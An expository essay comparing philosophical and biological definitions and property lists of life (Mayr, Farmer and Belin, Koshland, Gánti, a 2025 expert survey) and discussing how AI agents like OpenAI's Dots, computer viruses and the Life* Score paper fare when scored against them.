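# List and cluster definitions of life, and how AI agents score against them

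## What a definition of life must do, and what an AI agent is

Biologists and philosophers have never agreed on a definition of life. Textbooks usually list characteristics instead, such as growth, reproduction and the use of energy. For most purposes that is enough, because most biologists study things that are clearly alive. It is less helpful to astrobiologists, who must decide what to look for on other planets, and to people trying to build life in a laboratory or a computer, who must decide what would count as success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life*, a survey of the debate, there are perhaps thousands of competing definitions, and no consensus is expected.

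The same question now arises about AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. It matters most directly to biocentrists, who think that all living things, and only living things, have a good of their own that matters morally. If they decided that an AI agent was alive, they would have to weigh its good along with a tree's or a beetle's; otherwise they would have no duties to it, however capable it was. The answer matters less to people who base moral standing on sentience, the capacity to feel.

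### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Traditionally, a definition is a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A condition is necessary if everything in the category meets it. A set of conditions is sufficient if anything that meets all of them belongs to the category. For example, "a closed flat figure with three straight sides" defines a triangle because every triangle fits the description and nothing else does.

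A definition of life in this form would begin "something is alive if and only if". It would have to include the clear cases, such as rabbits, oaks and bacteria, and also sort new cases that are still undecided. One counterexample is enough to refute such a definition. A living thing that lacks one of the conditions shows that the condition is not necessary, and a lifeless thing that meets all of them shows that together they are not sufficient.

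Daniel Koshland, a biochemist at Berkeley and a former editor of *Science*, described a conference where eminent scientists spent hours proposing one-sentence definitions of life and finding flaws in each other's. Finally one suggested the ability to reproduce, and everyone nodded until somebody pointed out that by this test a single rabbit is dead, while a male and a female together are alive.

Koshland's one-sentence definition allows for the rabbit, which cannot reproduce alone. It requires an organism to be able to metabolise (convert matter and energy from outside into its own parts and activity), defend itself against injury, respond to stimuli and be "at least a partner in reproduction". This still fails for the mule, the almost always sterile offspring of a horse and a donkey. A mule eats, heals and responds to stimuli, and no biologist doubts that it is alive. Requiring only that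 a living thing have parents that reproduced would include the mule, but it would also include a dead mule. Koshland was not happy with the one-sentence version either, and went on to write a list.

Viruses are hard to classify for a different reason. They have genes, mutate and evolve by natural selection, but they have no metabolism of their own and can copy themselves only with the machinery of a cell they have infected. Definitions based on evolution therefore tend to include viruses, while those that require independent metabolism exclude them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a third position, that a virus is alive inside an infected cell and is something like a seed the rest of the time. Dependence on other organisms is a weak reason to exclude viruses. Humans rely on bacteria for some of the chemistry that keeps them alive, and the Acidianus two-tailed virus grows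 its tails outside its host, without the host's resources.

Dry seeds and frozen organisms that can be revived are also problems for any definition that requires current metabolism. A dry seed shows almost no metabolism, growth or response to its surroundings, sometimes for years, and a frozen organism is in much the same state. The obvious fix is to require only the capacity to metabolise, but then the definition must specify the conditions under which that capacity counts. A seed needs water and warmth. If needing a suitable cell is also allowed, a virus arguably has the capacity too.

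The remaining standard cases are lifeless things that meet some of the criteria for life. A crystal in a saturated solution grows, and a fragment broken from it can start another crystal with the same structure, so neither growth nor loosely defined reproduction is sufficient for life. Fire also grows and spreads, and it takes in fuel and oxygen and releases heat, so using energy is not sufficient either.

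Adding conditions to a definition of life easily excludes crystals and fire, and brings the definition closer to being sufficient. But each added condition may not be necessary, because some living thing may fail it. NASA's working definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", has this problem. It excludes fire, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it may include viruses while excluding mules. It is also hard to apply. The chemist Pier Luigi Luisi asked whether explorers who found a colony of blobs on another planet should wait a few million years to see if they evolved.

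NASA's wording also has a problem when applied to AI, because "chemical" excludes software whatever the software does. Excluding software may be right, but the word "chemical" is not a reason to do so. Defining life as carbon-based likewise rules out silicon life without argument, and it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

Two alternatives do not require necessary and sufficient conditions. A list definition characterises life by several properties, with no claim that each is necessary or that together they are sufficient. Three lists can be used this way, one by Ernst Mayr, one by Koshland, and one by Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin. They contain 23 items in total.

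On a cluster view, life is a category whose members share many properties that tend to occur together, but no single property is required. In Richard Boyd's version, the best known, some mechanism causes the properties to occur together.

Either approach counts the mule and the seed as living things that lack a property or two, so they are no longer counterexamples. But both approaches lose some precision. Anyone who classifies by resemblance to typical cases needs to explain which resemblances matter, how much and why, and a bare list does not include that explanation.

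### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a trained model running in software that gives it tools, memory and a goal, so that it acts over many steps. A current example is OpenAI's Dots, which launched in September 2026 for customers on the company's more expensive plans. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on December 2. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and held it until he approved.

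Any such agent is built around a model, which in practice is a very large file of numbers called the weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to input. The file does nothing until a computer loads it and carries out the calculation, which produces the output a small piece at a time. Each calculation in progress is a running instance, and a company can run a great many instances at once from identical copies of the weights.

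Ordinary software, which engineers often call a harness, surrounds the instance. It passes the user's request to the model, carries out the actions that the model's output specifies (such as opening a web page), and feeds the results back so the model can produce the next step. Without this loop, the model would answer once and stop.

The harness also affects how capable the agent is, so not everything an agent can do comes from its weights. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model on which Dots launched, scored 66% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with a better-equipped one.

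Memory is another separate component. ChatGPT, the product that includes Dots, has had a memory feature since April 2024, at first a list of saved details about the user. OpenAI says the feature is meant to let a new conversation start from shared context. Saving a detail does not require changing the model's weights, because the software stores it and later includes it in the model's input with the new request. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from this memory and then learns how its user likes to work.

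Dots have an unusually wide range of tools. Each has its own computer in the cloud and can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026), a first-hand account from the week of the launch, describes the computer as a virtual Linux machine, which is a simulated computer that runs on shared hardware. Voorhees's dot, which he named Puck, could at first use only that machine, and it asked for permission when tasks required more.

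Users set a dot's goals but don't specify every step. When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help. Riley reports that during this time the dot's connections to the user's apps are read-only, so it cannot send messages or change anything. Actions that could affect a user's accounts or share information must first pass an automatic review. A monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern, and the user can pause it at any time.

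All of this depends on data centres that people power, cool and repair. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, called dots' abilities "compute-heavy" and said that OpenAI would need a breakthrough in efficiency before it could offer them widely. OpenAI says it has now had one. The company also trains the models, decides which of them a dot will use and replaces them when it has better ones. A dot has no control over these decisions and cannot keep itself running if OpenAI withdraws the service.

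### Which thing is the candidate?

An AI agent has many parts, so the question "is it alive?" is ambiguous. It could refer to the weights, one running agent, or a lineage, meaning a line of ancestors and descendants. An AI lineage consists of successive models and the copies people make of them.

One could argue that the weights are the agent, since they are what a company copies and they remain when a conversation ends. This makes them a little like a genome or a dormant seed. But unlike a file of weights, a seed contains the machinery that will start up when water arrives.

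The weights also don't correspond to any one agent. Forlini reports that in November 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that sends a dot's tasks to different models to save computing power. Tasks began to run on GPT-6.1 Terra, and OpenAI then released two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A dot such as Puck could therefore handle one request with one set of weights and the next with another. Its memory, computer, permissions and continuing relationship with one user would make it the same dot throughout.

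One running agent is therefore the main unit of scoring. It includes whichever model is doing the calculating at the time, along with the harness, the memory, the tools and the goal. This is the nearest counterpart to an individual organism, and it is probably what most people have in mind when they wonder whether an AI is alive. The data centre and the company are part of the agent's surroundings, as a heated greenhouse and its gardener are part of an orchid's.

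The boundary is not perfectly clear. OpenAI allowed each user only one dot at launch, and Voorhees got around the limit by moving large projects into separate threads in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and leaving the dot to manage them. Those threads could be considered parts of Puck or other agents working under it. Biologists have similar arguments about ants and bees, because in some species most members of a colony never breed and instead care for the young of those that do, so the colony itself looks in some respects like the organism. Despite this uncertainty, we can still ask whether a single dot is alive, as we can with a single ant.

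Some properties don't apply to a single running agent, though. Populations evolve over generations, so no single rabbit evolves, and neither does a single dot. The philosopher Emily Parke, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguishes accounts of life that apply to individuals from accounts that apply first to collectives and only derivatively to their members. For properties that belong to collectives, the lineage is a fairer candidate than the running agent, so it serves as the second unit. An example is the line from GPT-5.6 Sol through GPT-6 Astra to the GPT-6.2 models.

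A score for AI has to state which unit it applies to. Otherwise, someone could count responsiveness from the running agent, descent from the lineage and a power supply from the data centre, and could reach a high total even though none of the three has all those properties. A rabbit, by contrast, responds and feeds itself as one animal, and it also belongs to the population that evolves.

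## Three lists of the properties of life

The three lists differ in large part because Ernst Mayr, Koshland, and Farmer and Belin wrote them for different purposes. Mayr wanted to show that biology is a science in its own right and not a branch of physics. Farmer and Belin wanted to explain how something artificial could be alive. Koshland wanted principles that would apply to life elsewhere in the universe and in laboratories as well as to the life we know.

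### Mayr's eight hallmarks

Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, published his list in 1982 in *The Growth of Biological Thought*. He thought these eight features, found together, set a living system apart from any inanimate object, but he did not mean the list as a definition. The Santa Barbara Independent quotes him calling attempts to define life "rather futile", since no special substance or force makes things alive. Bedau (1998) gives the list in *Four Puzzles about Life* and calls it representative and influential. Nearly all the examples below come from Mayr's later essay *Is Biology an autonomous Science?*, which discusses most of the same features.

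1. Living systems have a complex, adaptive organisation at every level, from the cell to the ecosystem. The weather and galaxies are complex too, but Mayr thought organisms more complex by several orders of magnitude. He pointed to the growth of a peacock's tail.
2. Living things contain a chemically unique set of very large molecules, such as DNA and RNA.
3. The important phenomena of life are mostly qualitative, not quantitative. The courtship displays of two species, for example, differ in kind and not just in amount.
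4. Living things form highly variable groups of unique individuals. Every mountain is unique as well, but the molecules in a crystal are identical, whereas members of a species differ even in their DNA.
5. Every organism has a genetic program, the product of a long evolutionary history, which makes it capable of teleonomic activity. Teleonomic means goal-directed because of a program, without any implied conscious purpose. Elsewhere, Mayr used the example of a bird setting off on its migration.
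6. Common descent defines classes of organisms. Chairs have no such connection with one another, and neither do lakes. They only fit the same description.
7. Organisms are the product of natural selection. A white star that becomes a red star is following its own internal course. A species changes because selection favours some of its varied members over others.
8. Living processes are especially unpredictable. One reason is that a whole organism has characteristics that nobody could deduce from complete knowledge of its parts.

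The second item is the only one on any of the three lists that requires special chemistry, and Mayr's comments make it less strict than it sounds. He wrote that the large molecules of life have extraordinary properties because of their size and complexity, but do not differ in principle from the smaller molecules in inanimate matter. He also wrote that organisms differ from inert matter in how they are organised, not in what they are made of.

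He wrote that nothing comparable to the genetic program exists in the inanimate world "except in man-made machines", an exception that matters for AI. A few lines later he described goal-directed activity as totally absent from the inanimate world, presumably no longer thinking of machines.

Mayr gave a different list of eight properties in *This Is Biology* (1997). *The Properties of Life*, a Rollins College web page, summarises it. He kept evolved programs, chemistry and organisation, and made teleonomic systems a separate item. He dropped unique individuals, common descent, natural selection, unpredictability and the emphasis on quality, and added regulation, a life cycle, a limited range of sizes, and openness to the surroundings. The later list focuses more on how an organism works and less on where it came from. Of Mayr's two lists, the 23 items include only the 1982 one.

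### Farmer and Belin's eight properties

Farmer and Belin wrote *Artificial Life* (1990) for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday, and it appeared in print in 1992. Farmer was a physicist at Los Alamos and Belin a lawyer. They predicted that a new class of organisms would emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design these organisms at first, but the organisms would then reproduce and evolve. To defend this prediction, Farmer and Belin had to say what being alive involves without assuming carbon, cells or DNA. They listed properties of life and described the list as incomplete and imprecise.

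1. Life is a pattern in space and time, not a particular material object. Our bodies replace most of their cells many times, but the pattern continues.
2. Living things reproduce themselves, or at least some related organisms do. The second half of this allows for mules.
3. A living thing stores a representation of itself. In natural organisms this is DNA, which the cell's protein and RNA machinery interprets.
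4. It has a metabolism. A virus has none of its own and uses its host's.
5. It interacts with its environment in ways that serve a function. It can respond to changes or anticipate them, and it creates and controls an environment inside itself.
6. Its parts depend on one another. Breaking a rock in two gives two smaller rocks, but breaking an organism in two often kills it.
7. It is stable under disturbances and insensitive to small changes, so it can keep its form and go on working in noisy surroundings.
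8. It belongs to a lineage that can evolve.

Farmer and Belin considered adding growth but decided against it, because mountains, rust and garbage dumps all grow, while many mature organisms do not. They also considered purposeful, or teleonomic, behaviour, which the biologist Jacques Monod had earlier made one of three defining qualities of life. They left it out because they thought it was as hard to define as life itself, whereas Mayr had included it in his fifth item. They then applied their list to computer viruses and suggested that life is a continuum.

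### Koshland's seven pillars

Koshland's 2002 list has seven pillars, whose initials spell PICERAS. He defined a pillar as an essential principle by which a living system operates. He distinguished these principles from the mechanisms that implement them on Earth, and allowed that other mechanisms might also implement them. He thought all seven seemed necessary for life, which is a stronger claim than a list definition makes, but one can use his list without accepting that claim.

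The first pillar is a program, an organised plan that describes the ingredients of a living system and how they interact over time. On Earth, DNA contains this plan. The second is improvisation, which means changing the program when conditions change. Koshland's example was a warm period that gives way to an ice age, making the program less effective. Living things on Earth improvise through mutation and selection.

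The sixth pillar, adaptability, includes responses such as pulling a hand out of a fire, for which improvisation is far too slow. It also includes hunger, which makes us look for food when our energy supplies run low. Koshland admitted that adaptability could arguably include improvisation, but he kept them separate because improvisation changes the program, while adaptability is a response that the program already makes possible. For example, a hare adapts by growing a white coat every winter, while a hare population improvises if the climate warms and, over many generations, fewer hares carry the genes for a white coat.

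Compartmentalisation, the third pillar, means having a container, and is easy to confuse with seclusion, the seventh. A membrane or skin keeps an organism's chemicals in and harmful ones out, and large organisms are subdivided into cells and organs. Reactions depend on concentrations, so diluting a cell's contents kills the cell, even though all the chemicals remain and are as active as before.

Seclusion means keeping the reactions inside the container separate. Thousands of them take place in a cell at once, and they would otherwise interfere with one another. Each enzyme, a molecule that speeds up reactions, works only on particular molecules, so the reactions stay separate without a wall between them. Koshland compared this to the insulation on an electrical wire. Some signals still have to pass from one set of reactions to another, but they do so only through specific channels.

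The fourth pillar is energy. Life involves constant movement of chemicals and of whole bodies, and a system with net movement cannot be in equilibrium. Organisms recycle many of their materials, as when plants take up the carbon dioxide that animals breathe out. But energy has to keep coming from outside, and on Earth most of it comes from the Sun.

The fifth pillar, regeneration, makes up for wear and losses. Koshland's main example was the heart, which lasts because the body keeps replacing the proteins in its muscle. He estimated that it beats about 92 million times in a lifetime, but he forgot to multiply by the 24 hours in a day. At 60 beats a minute for 70 years, the total is over two billion, which strengthens his point.

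Koshland also included reproduction in regeneration. The body's repairs are slightly imperfect, and the small losses add up to ageing. Living things get around this by starting over, as when a bacterium divides or an animal gives birth. Reproduction therefore has no pillar of its own, even though his one-sentence definition required an organism to be at least a partner in it.

Koshland reasoned that if repair were perfect, an individual could live forever, and life would no longer need death or heredity. But new generations also provide the mutations that improvisation depends on, so the program would have to change in some other way. For humans, he imagined deliberate changes made by "a supreme council of wise Solomons", though he did not recommend it. In principle, then, something could have all seven pillars without ever reproducing, and its program could change by design instead of by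 natural selection.

### Where the lists overlap and differ

The table puts items that cover similar ground in the same row. Brackets show where an item also covers part of another row.

| Property | Mayr (1982) | Farmer and Belin (1990) | Koshland (2002) | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored program | Genetic program and teleonomic activity | Self-representation | Program | Individual |
| Organisation | Complex, adaptive organisation | Pattern in space and time; interdependent parts | None | Individual |
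| Response to surroundings | (Complex organisation) | Functional interactions with the environment | Adaptability | Individual |
| Stability | (Complex organisation) | Stability under disturbances | (Adaptability; regeneration) | Individual |
| Qualitative character | Qualitative phenomena | None | None | Both |
| Unpredictability | Unpredictable processes | None | None | Both |
| Use of energy | (Complex organisation) | Metabolism | Energy | Individual |
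| Special chemistry | Unique large molecules | None | None | Individual |
| Container | None | (Functional interactions) | Compartmentalisation | Individual |
| Separation of processes | None | None | Seclusion | Individual |
| Repair | None | (Pattern in space and time) | Regeneration | Individual |
| Reproduction | (Complex organisation) | Self-reproduction | (Regeneration) | Individual or its relatives |
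| Variation | Unique individuals in variable groups | None | (Improvisation) | Lineage |
| Common descent | Classes defined by descent | (Ability to evolve) | None | Lineage |
| Evolution | Product of natural selection | Ability to evolve | Improvisation | Lineage |

Only two properties, a stored program and evolution, have their own item on all three lists. Mayr has no separate item for metabolism or reproduction because his first item, on complexity, covers them. He regarded responding, using energy, growing and replicating as capacities that organisms have because they are so complex.

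None of the three lists has growth as an item. *The Properties of Life* also summarises the list in Neil Campbell's textbook *Biology*, which does include it. Campbell's other six properties are order, reproduction, use of energy, response to the environment, homeostasis (keeping internal conditions steady) and evolutionary adaptation. Farmer and Belin have an equivalent for each of these six, although they were trying to describe life in any medium and Campbell was writing for biology students.

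A requirement for special chemistry has a smaller effect in a list than in a definition. The word "chemical" in NASA's definition excludes software completely, but on Mayr's list software fails only one of eight items for lacking the right molecules. Koshland's list has no item for special chemistry, though he explains two of his pillars, compartmentalisation and seclusion, almost entirely in terms of chemicals. Software has no chemical concentrations to maintain, so whether it could have these two pillars depends on whether we apply the general principle behind each or the mechanism he describes.

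Some items on the same list also overlap, which affects any count of them. Three of Mayr's items (the evolved program, common descent and natural selection) are about an organism's history, so an artificial organism newly designed from scratch could fail all three because it had no ancestors. It might still pass the equivalent items on the other two lists. Farmer and Belin require only that its lineage be able to evolve, and Koshland requires only that it have some way to change its program.

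### What must be true of an individual, and what need not be

Most items describe an individual, but variation, common descent and evolution describe a lineage. Farmer and Belin made this point about their last item, and added that having a lineage is an important feature of living systems. Reproduction is hard to classify because individuals do it, but many never will.

The Hungarian biochemist Tibor Gánti dealt with this by dividing his criteria for life into two groups. Every living thing must meet the "real" criteria for as long as it is alive. It must be a unit that cannot be divided without losing its character, and it must have a metabolism. It must be stable, carry information that is useful to the whole, and regulate its own processes.

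Gánti's "potential" criteria are the ability to grow and reproduce, the ability to change in ways that offspring inherit and so to evolve, and mortality. An individual can be alive without meeting them, but the living world could not have lasted or developed if no organisms met them. A mule meets all the real criteria but does not reproduce, so Gánti counts it as alive without needing special wording about its relatives.

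Gánti's division works well for Farmer and Belin's list. Self-reproduction and the ability to evolve become potential criteria, and the other six properties must be true of the individual. On Koshland's list, only improvisation would clearly become a potential criterion. Mayr's list is harder to divide this way because common descent and natural selection are facts about the past, not abilities. A sterile mule, for example, still has evolved ancestors.

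Dividing the items also affects how much a failure should count. On a plain list, a mule's inability to reproduce and a stone's lack of metabolism each count as one missing item. Gánti would say that the mule's infertility is irrelevant to whether it is alive, while the stone's lack of metabolism is enough to rule it out. But he can say this only because he treats the real criteria as necessary, which brings back the difficulties of traditional definitions, such as how to classify a dry seed.

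### Describing life and explaining it

Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo, Juli Peretó and Alvaro Moreno made the main criticism of lists in 2004. They argued that a checklist describes living things without explaining how their properties depend on one another or why they occur together. Their own definition relies on autonomy and open-ended evolution. An autonomous system, roughly, uses energy to build and maintain itself, and evolution is open-ended if there is no fixed limit to the new forms it can produce.

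This criticism applies most to Mayr's list. Bedau found it puzzling that such different properties occur together in nature, especially as nonliving things can have any one of them. He proposed an explanation based on continuing adaptation. The criticism applies less to Koshland's list, because he gives reasons for his pillars and often connects them, which at least partly explains why they belong together. For example, a living system needs a container because its reactions depend on concentrations, and it needs regeneration because those reactions cause losses.

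One reply is that biologists use lists like these every day with little disagreement, and that a botanist does not need a theory of life to know that an oak is alive. Bedau notes in a later chapter, *What is life?*, that most lists of hallmarks overlap substantially, although they vary somewhat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people avoid the question of what life is, sometimes by ignoring the marginal cases or accepting that the boundary is fuzzy.

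The philosopher of biology Jean Gayon gives a further reason not to expect an explanation. He argues that "life" is not a theoretical concept in modern biology the way "gene" is, or the way "force" is in physics. Biologists use genes to explain why offspring resemble their parents, but they don't explain anything by saying that an organism contains life. According to Gayon, the everyday notion of life is mostly about the contrast between living and nonliving. If he is right, a list that separates the two in the usual way may be all that most biologists need.

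This is a good defence of lists as they are normally used, but it does not help much with AI. An agent may have only some of the properties, and agreement that oaks are alive doesn't tell us which properties matter most.

### Sixty-eight definitions

People agree that oaks are alive, but they still disagree about how to define life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the lack of progress partly to disputes about what a definition should include and how abstract it should be, and partly to disputes about what a definition is. In *What Lives?* (2025; published in *Biological Theory* in 2026), Bender, Kofman and colleagues tried to find out how much present-day experts disagree.

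They emailed researchers whose published work was relevant and asked each to define life, or argue that it cannot be defined, in about three sentences. They analysed 68 replies from 14 countries, including two of their own. Of the 68, 41 came from people working in the United States. Some replies were very short, such as Andy Adamatzky's "Reproduction. with mutations." Audrey Dussutour's was close to a list definition, naming five abilities: to reproduce, regulate oneself, respond to stimuli, be plastic, and produce and use energy.

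Bender and colleagues first sorted the replies by hand, placing some in more than one category. The most common theme was dynamics, including self-organisation, which appeared in 29% of the definitions. Energy and thermodynamics appeared in 26%, and information or pattern in 25%. Only 14 of the 68 definitions were placed under reproduction, evolution and heredity, and only eight under material composition. Only a minority of this group would therefore require Mayr's special molecules or share his emphasis on ancestry.

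The team then had three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, compare every pair of definitions. Each model scored each pair six times, three times with the definitions in each order, on a scale from −1 (opposing frameworks) to 1 (full agreement). The final score for each pair, *r*, was the average of these 18 scores.

To sort the definitions into groups, the researchers converted each score into a distance, √(2(1 − *r*)), which is 0 for a pair in full agreement and 2 for complete opposition. A program started with each definition in its own group and repeatedly merged the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by their least similar members. The researchers set the cutoff where further merging would start to combine clearly different ideas.

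This left eight groups. The largest has 24 definitions, which describe life as a self-maintaining system that processes information and pursues goals. Another group has 21, which describe it as a self-organising process that uses energy to stay far from equilibrium. These two groups overlap and together contain 66% of the definitions.

The other six groups are much smaller. Eight definitions combine self-replication with the use of energy, and three treat life as information that copies itself. Four describe a pattern that sustains itself, and two emphasise movement and relationships with others. Four more express scepticism about any universal definition. In the last two, the difference between living and nonliving things comes from the observer. Chris Fields, for example, wrote that to be alive is "to be considered alive by systems that consider themselves alive".

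Bender and colleagues see an emerging consensus in the two large groups, but that seems too strong. They chose the experts themselves and say that the sample does not represent any field. The three models, run separately, also grouped the definitions differently. Each produced between 7 and 11 groups, and all three matched on whether two definitions belonged together for only 53.7% of the pairs.

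How a definition is grouped can depend heavily on the model. In the supplement to the journal version, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o put Chris Adami's definition, which begins "Life is information that can replicate itself", in a group of nine that emphasised information and computation. In a separate file, they show that another model put it with Adamatzky's and Rita Pizzi's in a group of three under the heading of self-replication. GPT-4o had put Pizzi's with František Baluška's instead.

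A more basic problem is that similar definitions can lead to different answers about a particular case. The study put Dussutour's and Baluška's definitions in the same one of its eight groups, but Dussutour names abilities that something without cells might have, while Baluška defines life as "Living Cells and All Their Constructs". Conversely, experts with very different definitions may agree about every familiar organism. The study measured how similar language models rated the definitions, not whether the experts would agree about a virus or an AI agent.

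Some of the replies are incompatible on AI. Pizzi's refers to carbon-based elements, while that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who co-wrote the study, explicitly allows for life on a computer. The contributors also argued by email. *Defining Life* (Kofman, Adami and colleagues, July 2026) includes the exchange and reports that experts still disagree about how to define life, and even about whether a definition is possible or useful.

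In discussing their results, Bender and colleagues suggested that the language models of the time might belong between the group that emphasises goals and information processing and the one that treats life as self-copying information. They reasoned that the models process information and show goal-directed behaviour but do not maintain themselves materially. They did not score any AI system against the definitions.

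## How a list is turned into a score

Scoring something against a list takes four steps. We choose what to judge (the unit), decide how literally to take each item (the reading), judge each item, and combine the judgements. People who disagree about a score tend to focus on the individual judgements, but the other three steps can change the result just as much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that textbook lists mix characteristics of organisms with those of their parts, interactions and history. Someone working down such a list can change the unit being scored without noticing. Dorin (1996) argued in *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities* that the unit must be the individual organism, because that is what people ordinarily call alive. He thought a definition covering only a whole line of descent, or a whole planet, would be "a definition for a new word".

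Dorin also thought that history was irrelevant. He argued that a cell that came together by chance would be just as alive as an identical cell with ancestors. This is a good reason to doubt that Mayr's items on descent and natural selection belong on a list at all. But anyone scoring Mayr's list has to include them, and those items require a unit that has a history.

The score also depends on how each item is interpreted. A phone takes in energy and uses it for its activities, but it does not build any part of itself. Taken literally, Farmer and Belin's item on metabolism excludes the phone, but the phone passes if the item only requires running on energy from outside. Two people who know the same facts about phones could therefore score the phone differently.

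### Two ways to combine the judgements

One way to combine the judgements is to require every item, as a traditional definition does. A single failure then rules the system out. The other is to take a weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the system's score on item i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that item. If the weights add up to 1, S also lies between 0 and 1. If the weights are also equal, S is the average score.

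The two methods can give different results, as with two hypothetical machines scored on a list of four equally weighted items. Machine A fully meets three items but cannot reproduce, while machine B meets all four only in part.

| | Uses energy | Repairs itself | Responds | Reproduces | S | Meets every item at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | No |
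| Machine B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

A has the higher weighted sum, but only B passes a test that requires a machine to meet every item at least partly. If the test required every item in full, both machines would fail.

A weighted sum suits a list definition better, because nobody using such a list claims every item is necessary. A mule has the same scores as machine A, and 0.75 is a more sensible result for a mule than failure. But a sum also lets high scores on some items make up for the complete absence of another, however important. Unless the weights differ, it counts half a metabolism the same as half a container. We also have to decide separately how high something must score to count as alive.

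### Computer viruses, scored twice

A computer virus is code that copies itself into other programs or onto other disks. Farmer and Belin concluded that computer viruses have most of the eight properties on their list, "except possibly the last two", which are stability and the ability to evolve. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, applied the same list with growth added and concluded that computer viruses are not alive.

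Neither paper used numbers. The table converts their comments into scores of 1, 0.5 or 0 and leaves out growth, so that the totals are comparable.

| Property | Farmer and Belin | Spafford |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in space and time | 1 | 1 |
| Self-reproduction | 1 | 0.5 |
| Self-representation | 1 | 1 |
| Metabolism | 1 | 0 |
| Functional interactions | 1 | 1 |
| Interdependent parts | 1 | 1 |
| Stability | 0.5 | 1 |
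| Ability to evolve | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total out of 8 | 7 | 5.5 |

With equal weights, S is 0.88 on the first scoring and 0.69 on the second. The two scorings differ most on metabolism. Farmer and Belin gave computer viruses credit for using their host's metabolism, as biological viruses do, because the code directs the computer's use of electrical energy. Spafford replied that the computer uses the energy, and would use the same amount if its owner were playing a game. Modern processors draw more power when busy, but his main point still holds because the computer does the work whichever program it runs.

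He had a similar doubt about reproduction. People can follow the blueprints for a photocopier to build a machine that copies the blueprints, but we wouldn't say that the blueprints reproduced themselves. Likewise, the computer copies the virus. This objection may be too broad, because a biological virus also depends on its host's machinery to make copies.

The two papers discuss stability under different disturbances. Farmer and Belin considered large electrical disturbances and changes to the virus's own instructions, and noted that erasing even one instruction can kill it. Spafford was impressed that viruses could run on many types of machine and cope with full disks and other errors. Both could be right, because the item does not specify what a living thing must be stable against.

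Spafford also largely agreed with Farmer and Belin on the facts about evolution. Computer viruses have family trees, but programmers made nearly all the changes. Some viruses alter their own code when they copy themselves, which makes them harder to detect. Spafford did not count this as evolution because the virus still does the same thing and a person designed how its code changes. Farmer and Belin likewise said that the viruses of their day did not evolve naturally, but they were more open to a partial score.

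Most of the gap between 7 and 5.5 comes from how the list is read, not from disagreement about how computer viruses work. If we required every item in full, the virus would fail under either scoring.

### The Life* Score

*Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki, 2025) gives each of Koshland's seven pillars a counterpart in AI. The program is the network's architecture and training code. Improvisation is learning on the fly, and adaptability is continual learning or the automatic adjustment of thresholds. Compartmentalisation is sandboxing, which confines software to its own area of a computer, and seclusion is access control. Regeneration is retraining, or setting corrupted data aside. Energy is computing resources such as processors and memory, although these are equipment that uses energy.

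The paper does the same for NASA's definition and for a dictionary definition based on growth, reproduction, functional activity and continual change. Alavi and colleagues use the term Life* for life-like organisation in any medium. In their logical version, a system has to meet every condition in one of the three definitions, with allowances for non-biological systems. They question whether a system needs Koshland's energy pillar.

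They also proposed a provisional weighted sum:

Life* Score = α(SelfMaint) + β(EmergComp) + γ(SelfRecog)

SelfMaint (self-maintenance) measures how well the system detects corrupted data without false alarms. EmergComp (emergent complexity) measures how far the system integrates information or develops new strategies. SelfRecog measures self-recognition. The weights α, β and γ can vary with the user's priorities. Alavi and colleagues tested self-maintenance and self-recognition but left measuring emergent complexity to future work, so they did not calculate a full Life* Score for any system.

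Only self-maintenance is close to one of Koshland's pillars. Self-recognition is not on any of the three lists, and an oak would presumably score zero on it.

The data-corruption test used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. The researchers swapped black and white in about 5% of the training images and gave those images random labels. A small additional network estimated how clean each image was, and the system flagged images that fell below a confidence threshold.

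At a threshold of 0.1, the system caught none of the corrupted images, and the classifier got about 1.4% of the test images wrong. At thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, it caught them all, but only by flagging nearly every image. That left the classifier almost nothing to learn from, and it got about 90% of the test images wrong. A self-adjusting threshold worked better, catching 60% to 70% of the corrupted images, though as many as four in five of the images it flagged were clean.

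Alavi and colleagues then compared four networks. The one with no defence reached 98.57% accuracy. Of the two that used the additional network, one rejected every image and the other rejected 68%, most of them clean. The most successful network had an eleventh category, "reject", alongside the ten digits. It rejected 4.87% of the images and was 98.72% accurate on the rest. Its reported scores for catching corrupted images and avoiding false alarms were perfect.

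The researchers compare this to an immune system, but the successful network learned to recognise only one kind of damage, from examples that people had labelled as damaged. The undefended network was only 0.15 percentage points less accurate, so there was little damage to recover from. By regeneration, Koshland meant replacing worn parts, which neither network did.

Alavi and colleagues anticipated the objection that this is ordinary anomaly detection. They replied that the process is a form of self-maintenance because adjustable thresholds protect the system's integrity. But their most successful network does not use an adjustable threshold.

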